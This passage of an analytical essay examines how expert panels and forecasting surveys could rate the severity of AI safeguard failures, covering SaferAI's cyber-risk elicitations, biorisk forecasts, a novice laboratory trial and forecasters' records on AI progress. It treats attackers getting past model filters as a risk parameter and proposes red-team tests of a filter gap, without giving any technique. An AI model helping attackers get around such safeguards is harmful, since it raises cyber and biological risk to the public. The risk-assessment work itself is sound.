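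The CJS floor gives some protection against understated ratings, because a manager cannot simply overrule a high total. A developer who wanted a lower rating would have to lower the individual scores that make up the total. On the hypothetical scale with bands four points wide, scoring two axes one point too low would move half of all findings down a band, and each individual score would look defensible. Capability gain is the easiest axis to understate, since the developer chooses which other tools to compare with and a zero ends the scoring.

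Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and if the developer overrode that expert, its leaders would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics. Later, a third-party clearinghouse would receive reports and grade them for all developers. Since 1988, software security has had a body that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors. The clearinghouse would be closer to nuclear practice, in which the regulator assigns a rating and the plant's operator can contest it. In an appeals process run by the developer, the developer assigns the rating and researchers can contest it, which works only if they know enough about the rating to challenge it.

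### What a panel would change

A structured panel could correct some of these faults. Others would survive any procedure for questioning experts.

| Weakness of the rubric | What would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Raters interpret a level differently | Questions about counts, with private first answers and then a discussion | Some ambiguity, as the NRC's pilot panels found |
| One score hides the rater's doubts | A probability for every level | Overconfidence about the worst outcomes |
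| Points on different axes are not comparable | Estimates of attackers, success rates and damage, which analysts multiply | Errors in the estimates, which also multiply |
| Levels have no unit | Nothing the panel does | Whoever sets the bands has to define them |
| The baseline moves | Tests of other models, and an expiry date on each rating | Uncertainty about what attackers can actually obtain |
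| Raters have a stake in the result | Outside judges, with the developer's engineers only explaining the system | The developer's control of the logs |

Discussion would probably help most with the question that divided Anthropic and the government, which was how far a technique might extend beyond what its finder has shown. Someone who has broken many safeguards and someone who builds them know different things about this. Each could give a probability before they talk, and a regulator could see both. Performance weighting would help less, because it does not correct for a rater's stake in the result.

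The main argument for a rubric is that one person can fill it in within an hour, while an IDEA panel takes weeks. But the two Idaho engineers' interviews about the pump took only 25 and 40 minutes. If the government had recruited a few independent specialists before June, two of them could have read Amazon's report that Friday and given separate estimates, while a third ran the same requests on other models. Officials would still have had to decide how large a risk justified shutting the models down.

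## Small expert panels in AI risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, has asked two small panels of specialists how much AI models would help cybercriminals. Both panels estimated quantities needed to rate a safeguard failure, though neither rated one. SaferAI published the first panel's raw answers, which show how much a five-minute discussion can change an expert's estimate.

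### A two-hour pilot

The pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario in which a criminal group breaks into a large American company with targeted phishing emails, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The panel estimated the probability that the group succeeds at one step of this attack, creating and deploying the malware. The organisers gave the experts a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated for a group without AI help.

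The organisers described the capability of the group's AI model using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest puzzle its model could solve.

The experts followed a compressed version of the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes per puzzle. They spent half of that time reading and then writing down a first estimate, five minutes discussing everyone's estimates, and the rest revising their own.

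The organisers invited 20 specialists, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend and two more left after the first hour, so seven finished. The organisers later dropped two of the seven because they had misread the question, so the estimates for the harder puzzles come from five people. One participant is also an author of the paper, and at least three others helped write SaferAI's next study, which suggests that few people know both AI and cybersecurity well.

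From these answers, Murray and colleagues estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that can solve the whole benchmark. Models have since improved so much that the second estimate is now more relevant, but it is also less reliable because the experts behind it split into two groups.

### Two groups, two answers

The organisers split the panel into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. These are the final estimates, in per cent, excluding those of the two dropped experts.

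| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

No expert's final answer for the hardest puzzle lies between 38% and 70%, so the published range of 40–65% contains none of the five answers. They average 58% because three of the five experts happened to be in group A. With two experts from group A and three from group B, the average would have been about 51%.

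Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Its members also thought the hardest puzzles came close to real malware work. Group B thought that developing real malware requires handling many connected problems at once, which isolated puzzles do not test. Its members also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well.

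Discussion probably contributed to this split, although the organisers may have happened to put the optimists about AI in one group. On the easiest puzzle, six of the seven experts gave first estimates between 25% and 35%, whichever group they were in. By the second puzzle, after a single discussion, everyone in group A gave a higher first estimate (35% to 55%) than everyone in group B (25% to 30%). If the experts had already held those views and the organisers had divided them at random, a split this clean would have occurred about 6% of the time. One member of group B also wrote, at the last puzzle, that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. However, the easiest puzzle may have been too easy to reveal a disagreement that already existed.

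Murray and colleagues suggest treating group B's figures as a cautious lower bound, but they are only the lower of two sets of answers, and a third group might have gone lower still. The split does show that agreement within one group can be misleading. Two experts in group B agreed on exactly 38%, and three in group A agreed on 70% or a little more, so a regulator who had hired only one group would have missed the disagreement between them. Dividing a severity panel into two groups that do not talk to each other would reveal this kind of disagreement at almost no extra cost.

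### From 75% to 30%

The largest revision in the pilot was on the easiest puzzle. One member of group B first wrote 75%, while the other two wrote 25% and 25.5%. After five minutes of discussion, the expert lowered the 75% to 30%. This change accounts for most of the fall in the whole panel's average from 35% to 28%.

The expert faced two colleagues who agreed with each other, moved most of the way towards them and still ended up a little higher than both. This may have been deference. However, someone who gives way only in public would probably drift back towards their own opinion when next answering alone, and this expert's first estimate for the second puzzle was 25.1%, lower than either colleague's.

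Anchoring on the 25% baseline cannot explain the 75% estimate, which was far from the baseline, but it may explain some of the later ones. One group B estimate was 25.1%, barely above the baseline, and two others were 25.5%. These estimates may also be sensible, since a model that can only solve a 7-minute puzzle should add very little.

The expert most likely misread the question. A 25% chance of success is a 75% chance of failure, so the expert may have answered the opposite question. Murray and colleagues report that some experts read the question differently from others, particularly for the early puzzles. If that happened here, the discussion worked as intended, but the expert wrote down no reason for either number, so nobody can be sure. This expert gave no answers after the second puzzle, so was probably one of the two who left early rather than one of the two the organisers dropped.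 A severity panel should ask for a sentence of explanation whenever someone revises an estimate by more than, say, a factor of two.

Other answers also suggest that experts interpreted the question differently. Two members of group A gave a lower final estimate for the 2-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one. A model that solves the harder puzzle can usually solve the easier one too, so the estimate should not fall. One of them explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity. That describes the puzzle fairly, but the question was about the model. Experts also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the puzzle every time or just once, so the question would have failed the clairvoyant test.

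The order of the puzzles may also have pushed the estimates up. The experts saw the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their number each time. The baseline affects every answer in the table. If the true figure without AI is 10%, the whole panel started from the wrong baseline, and its agreement on the easiest puzzle would not reveal the mistake.

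### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI's second study was far more ambitious. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts provided estimates for only one of the scenarios, and language models simulating experts provided them for the other eight.

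In the human panel's scenario, a group of about ten criminals attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. They exploit a flaw in its public web application, copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Each expert estimated ten quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, their attempts per year and the chance of success at each step, for AI models of five strengths. Each of the resulting 50 estimates followed the IDEA protocol's four-part format. Superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) led the online workshop between the two rounds. SaferAI estimates that modeling one such scenario costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks.

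The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the difference arises because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while quantities such as the number of attackers have no such limit. But the experts also had real differences of opinion at the workshop. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by the gangs that supply the software. One gang, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could bypass the gangs by using old, freely available ransomware, but some replied that victims only pay groups with a reputation.

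The benchmarks were little help with questions like the size of a ransom. The organisers tied that estimate to Cybench, partly because a model's performance on its cryptography puzzles gives some indication of how well the model could encrypt files. Experts therefore had to infer how a negotiation would go from a model's ability to solve cryptography puzzles. Many felt they could not generalise from the benchmark to the victim's decision to pay.

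Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the panel's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may be justified, since an outlier may know something the others don't. The study could not measure calibration because none of these questions had a known answer. Neither SaferAI paper reports testing its experts on seed questions.

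Some answers looked like careless mistakes, even though the elicitation ran for several weeks. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same number for all five levels of AI capability.

### How the estimates become yearly damage

The calculation starts with a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI:

10 groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

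The modellers used judgement to set each of these figures before the panel met. They estimated the number of groups by starting with about 700 ransomware affiliates (criminals who carry out attacks with a gang's software) and assuming that some 200 of them were ten-person groups. They kept the 40% that attack companies of this size, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40. For the number of attempts per group, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the modellers settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the two figures gives 75 attempts a year at the low ends of the ranges and 20,000 at the high ends. An outside expert reviewed each baseline, but only after seeing the finished version, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that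 this may have anchored the reviewers.

The 6.4% overall chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, from getting into the network (60%) and running code there (50%) to encrypting the files (80%). Small increases compound, so if AI raised the chance of success by ten percentage points at four of these steps, the overall chance could rise from 6.4% to 11.8%.

A Bayesian network then combines the panel's estimates. This is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each one depend on the quantities that feed into it. The calculation runs as follows:

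1. The user sets the strength of the AI by choosing the hardest task it can solve in Cybench and in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws.
2. For each quantity, the program fits a probability curve to each expert's four-part answer.
3. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values together.
4. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution of yearly damage.

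Step 3 gives every expert the same chance of selection, so the experts are weighted equally. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, which keeps that person's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups making 200 attempts each, and another expects 40 groups making 500 each. Their totals are 2,000 and 20,000 attacks, which average 11,000. If the program mixed one expert's groups with the other's attempts, the average would fall to 8,750, and the second expert's total of 20,000 would come up in a quarter of draws instead of half.

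In the human panel's result, a small share of very bad outcomes pulled the average yearly damage with AI help above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. As in the filter example, the severity band could therefore depend on whether it is based on the average or the median.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. This makes the models harder to use with a severity scale whose bands are in dollars, because the band depends on the absolute figure. But a developer could still use such a model to rank two findings that affect the same kind of attack. If the model's estimate of the number of criminal groups is three times too high, it overstates both findings by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

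### Access and success

Neither panel estimated the chance that criminals gain access to a model's full abilities, which is usually what a safeguard failure changes most directly. In the pilot, the organisers told the experts to assume that the criminals already had this access, either by getting past the safeguards or by obtaining a copy of the model. The experts then estimated the chance of success given that access.

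An attacker's overall chance of success depends on both:

chance of success = access × success with the model + (1 − access) × success without it

Here "access" is the probability that the attacker gets the help they want. If a failure changes only access, it follows that:

added chance of success = rise in access × (success with the model − success without it)

Suppose 20% of attackers could get past a working filter, and a failure raises this to 60%. The table applies this 40-percentage-point increase to the pilot's estimates, using the 25% baseline.

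| Estimate | Success with the model | Gain from having access | Added chance because of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of early 2025 | 30–35% | 5–10 points | 2–4 points |
| Group B, hardest puzzle | 38% | 13 points | 5 points |
| Group A, hardest puzzle | 72% | 47 points | 19 points |

If 90% of attackers could get past the filter anyway and the failure raised that share to 95%, even group A's estimate would imply an increase of only about 2 points.

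The December study also assumes that every attacker has full access. Murray and colleagues explain that determined attackers can still get around the safeguards of leading models, and that a factor for access will become more important as safeguards improve. Taken literally, their assumption would give every safeguard failure a severity of zero, because a failure cannot increase access that is already full. Using these models to rate findings therefore requires adding an access factor. It should apply only to the damage that AI adds, since the baseline of $102 million a year does not depend on AI.

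The same reasoning gives a dollar figure for the nine-day filter failure. Suppose a panel puts the yearly damage from this type of ransomware at $300 million if every group has the developer's model, and the failure raises access by 40 points for nine days:

0.4 × ($300 million − $102 million) × 9/365 = about $2 million

If the panel had estimated $150 million, the result would have been about $470,000, below a "high" band that starts at $1 million. The calculation leaves out attackers who got working code during the gap and kept using it after the filter came back on, but it includes groups that could have got the same help from another developer's model.

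Access is the easier of the two factors to check. A red team can try to get the same help with the filter on and with the gap open, and count how many testers succeed each time. Criminals may be more patient than testers, but a developer could finish this experiment within days. The panel could then spend its time judging how much access would help an attacker.

### Many small questions or one large one

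The December study assumes that experts do better with many narrow questions than with one broad one. Fabien Roger, a researcher who had commented on a draft of the pilot paper, doubts this. Roger guesses that SaferAI would get better estimates by describing an AI model in detail to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly for the yearly damage.

Experts may know much more about an AI model than its scores on two benchmarks. Multiplying separate risk factors also leaves out how they affect one another. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attack. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds. A risk model with independent factors then predicts twice the damage. If higher profits also double the number of attackers, the damage quadruples. If defenders then cut the success rate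 by three-quarters, the damage returns to its original level. An expert who estimates the overall damage can take these effects into account, at least roughly.

Roger also thinks agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement. If experts agree about every step but would give very different totals, they must disagree with the model the organisers chose to connect the steps. Roger still wants experts to explain their estimates, with explicit calculations if they like, so that others can check the reasoning.

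Jakub Kryś, a co-author of the December study, replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. Kryś also pointed to a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of breaking questions down, but conceded that the studies may not apply to this kind of modelling. Kryś's main worry about the broad question is that each expert would picture a different scenario. The range of answers would then reflect different readings of the question, and nobody could tell how much the experts disagreed about the risk. A total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know.

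Kryś accepted much of the criticism, though. The models assume that criminals and defenders do not react to each other, which Kryś called probably their biggest drawback. Kryś was also unsure whether the accuracy gained on each small question remains after the answers are multiplied together. SaferAI would like to ask both small and broad questions and use the broad answers to correct the detailed models, but has not had the time or money.

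The pilot supports Kryś's worry about interpretation. Its experts interpreted even a question about a single step in several ways, and a question about all the damage in a year leaves much more room for differing interpretations. But the experts' most important disagreement was over whether puzzles predict real attacks. Roger wants experts to weigh broad considerations like this one, and dividing the problem into more steps would not have settled it. Neither side will have much evidence about accuracy until someone tests both methods on questions with known answers.

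Murray and colleagues describe an intermediate option, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, that multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. The answers are bands that span whole powers of ten. A severity panel could use an equally coarse method, with a separate factor for access.

For a single finding, a panel can estimate both the total and the factors that multiply to give it, because this takes perhaps five estimates rather than 50. The experts should give their total first and in private, so that the product of their smaller estimates does not anchor it. Suppose the factors multiply to $2 million for the nine-day gap, but the experts' direct estimates centre on $20 million. The organisers should then ask what the calculation leaves out. For example, the experts may expect that word of the gap spread among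 criminals, and investigators could check the logs for signs of this. If nobody can name an omission, the larger figure may reflect only a general unease about AI, and the regulator would have reason to give it less weight.

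## Large surveys of AI experts and how their forecasts fared

Unlike SaferAI's panels, several larger surveys of AI experts included some questions whose answers are now known. Experts generally underestimated how well AI models would perform in tests, but in the one large laboratory trial they overestimated how well people using the models would perform.

### A yearly risk of 0.3%

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the largest study so far of expert views on AI and biological weapons. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various abilities. The table gives the experts' medians.

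| Imagined situation | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A good test score is only a sign of what AI might help people do, whereas half of all non-experts making live influenza virus would be an enormous change in the world. Yet the median risk is slightly lower in the influenza scenario, at 1.25% compared with 1.5%. With 46 experts, that difference may be noise, but one would expect the influenza scenario to have a much higher figure. Some experts may have felt that AI makes the risk a few times higher and given a similar figure whatever the details.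 A severity panel can check for this by including two scenarios that should get very different answers.

The last two rows are the closest to what a severity panel needs, because they estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. Suppose that in this imagined world a developer's biology filter fails for nine days. If the filter accounted for the whole drop of 0.85 percentage points, the failure would add 0.85% × 9/365, or about 1 in 4,800, to the chance of an epidemic. At 100,000 deaths, that is about 21 expected deaths. This estimate could be too low because it uses the minimum number of deaths, but it could also be too high because the drop was for a whole package of safeguards, which included screening DNA orders and keeping the most capable models proprietary. A severity rating would need a separate figure for the filter.

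The experts also disagreed more than the medians suggest. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 experts and superforecasters nearly the same question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their version counted accidents as well as attacks, and either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage qualified. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the group said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The middle half of the answers would span at least three bands on a scale where each band is ten times as wide as the last.

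### Six numbers for one kind of attack

A risk model makes it easier to see where such differences come from. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only epidemics that a lone attacker or a very small group causes deliberately. Its model has six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities or suppliers would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

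Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI coaches attackers in lab work and planning. In that future, the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises from about 1% to 11%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the yearly chance of an epidemic, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | With AI coaching |
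|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Median of the reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

Righetti's estimate of expected deaths per year rises from 2,000 to 14,000, and the reviewers' estimate rises from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers were commenting on a finished report and its figures may have anchored them. The ranges are also so wide that the two columns overlap, and Righetti's upper limit with AI coaching is nearly 90 times the lower limit.

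The model's main advantage is that experiments can replace some of its guesses, such as how many beginners succeed in a laboratory with and without AI. It still relies on an estimate of how many people would try to start an epidemic, which no trial can measure. Righetti puts this at about 3 in 10 million a year among people with laboratory-based biology doctorates.

### Twenty-four risks and 100 points

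*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much broader Delphi study led by MIT, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI-enabled weapons. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

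The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe if nothing changes was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With pragmatic efforts, the estimates for both fell to 12%, and the estimate for competitive pressure among developers fell from 17% to 7%, but no estimate fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues did not specify what the efforts would be, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

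These figures are much higher than the epidemic forecasts. A yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, and even 1.5% a year comes to about 7%. Part of the gap arises because the 21% also covers cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. A loss of $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than a million deaths. If an expert adds up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year is enough to reach it. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm.

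The question format probably inflated the top level too. People who divide probability among listed categories tend towards equal shares, especially when they know little. With five levels, an equal split puts 20% on catastrophe. If the organisers had divided the top level in two, an equal split would have put 33% on the same outcomes. Even a minority of such answers can raise the average a lot. If 30% of experts split their points evenly and the other 70% give catastrophe 2%, the average is 7.4%. Small probabilities are also hard to express in points. An expert who uses whole numbers and thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 has to write either zero or one point, which is ten times too high.

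The experts' averages also imply that the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic by 2030 is at least 2.1, because 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance and the other six at least 5%. This total doesn't depend on how closely the risks are linked, although one disaster could count under several headings. The experts never had to consider the total, and some might have lowered their figures if the organisers had shown it to them.

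Sampling may have pushed in the same direction. Direct invitations and colleagues' nominations reached 826 people, of whom 163 took part. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people who choose to work on a risk are likely to think it serious. The rankings for overreliance on AI are some evidence against a simple bias of this kind, since it came eighth when all the experts named their top concerns but only 20th when its own specialists rated its severity.

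Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, but consider the results consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. Inflated probabilities for the top severity level have a limited effect on the ranking of the 24 risks if all are inflated about equally. A severity rating, however, depends on the absolute figure. Asking for a probability for every band is otherwise a sensible format, but a panel that uses it should test whether it inflates the top band. Half the members could receive the top band as one category and the other half as two. If the second group assigns much more total probability to that band, the format is influencing the estimates. Members should also be able to enter odds such as 1 in 10,000.

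### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the kind of trial that could inform Righetti's model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

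Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody showed the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to choose. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

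Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, as did four of the 77 with AI. Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
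| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Hong and colleagues had made a similar mistake when they planned the trial, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

Chance could explain the miss for the internet group but not for the AI group. If the true success rate without AI was 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would occur about 9% of the time. If the true rate with AI was 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about once in a million trials. Even if the true rate with AI was 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, so few successes would occur only about once in 280 trials.

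Still, the trial does not show that AI was useless. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a statistical model that combines the evidence from all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by an estimated factor of about 1.3, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. At the top of that range, AI would raise success from 6.6% to about 15.5%. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

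Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not always tell when a model was wrong or think of the right follow-up question. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. A determined attacker might get more help from the same models, and newer models may be more helpful.

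### Virologists and superforecasters

Virologists had the most relevant knowledge but made the largest errors. But Parry and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking of the groups. A gap as large as the one between virologists and everyone else on the AI forecast would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time, and one as large as that between superforecasters and the experts about 24% of the time. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples.

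The virologists' biggest error was underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI, perhaps because they have long found the tasks routine. Their medians imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.3, which matches the estimate from the combined evidence, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. Dividing one group median by another is a rough method, and the estimate from the combined evidence is very uncertain. But a severity rating depends on how much AI adds, and the superforecasters did not clearly predict that better than the virologists.

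The forecasters changed their views of epidemics only a little after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, as usually happens once forecasters have seen each other's figures. If a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median would still be only 0.7%.

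Before the results were known, the 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. Seed questions about laboratory skills would therefore have done little to settle how likely an epidemic was.

### What experts thought would take until 2030

One forecast in the July 2025 study was far off in the opposite direction. Most of the experts and superforecasters surveyed expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study appeared.

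This also tested the experts' conditional forecast, which put the risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level by early 2026. AI did, but the median in the later survey was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it suggests that a capability can seem more alarming as a hypothesis than once it has arrived. A severity panel faces a similar problem when it estimates the harm "if an attacker gets past the filter", so it should describe concretely what the attacker would then have.

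Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in an older tournament, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It collected forecasts from 169 of them, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that came true. On average, experts gave these results a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. Three were scores on standard tests, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

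Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Expecting little change works well until something changes fast, which may explain why superforecasters do well in some settings and badly on AI. Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, which matters for severity ratings.

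People who expect rapid AI progress forecast that progress better, but not always its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers predictions that 421 people made early in 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most of them were recruited through a newsletter and social media, and half of the group expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

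| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

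The forecasters' largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench, which SaferAI used to describe the AI in its risk models. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI sees this as another case of people underestimating how much AI helps novices, but the rating was OpenAI's own judgement about its models. Hong and colleagues measured what novices did and found at most a modest benefit, though with models from earlier in the year. Whether the forecasters were too cautious depends partly on whether they are judged against OpenAI's rating or this measured benefit.

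### The 2026 results

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, collected in August and September 2025. LEAP's forecasts can go out of date quickly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a wave that opened on 20 April 2026. The panel predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

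Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results up to October. Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most other members' forecasts. AI reached 94% in September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

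Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI researchers somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even successful forecasters have underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By early March, the estimate for the newest model was already about 12 hours, up from five, though this was a rough measurement with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative.

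Some forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to roughly 75%. A panel can therefore overshoot if it assumes that everything will go faster than experts expect.

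### Which way a severity rating would err

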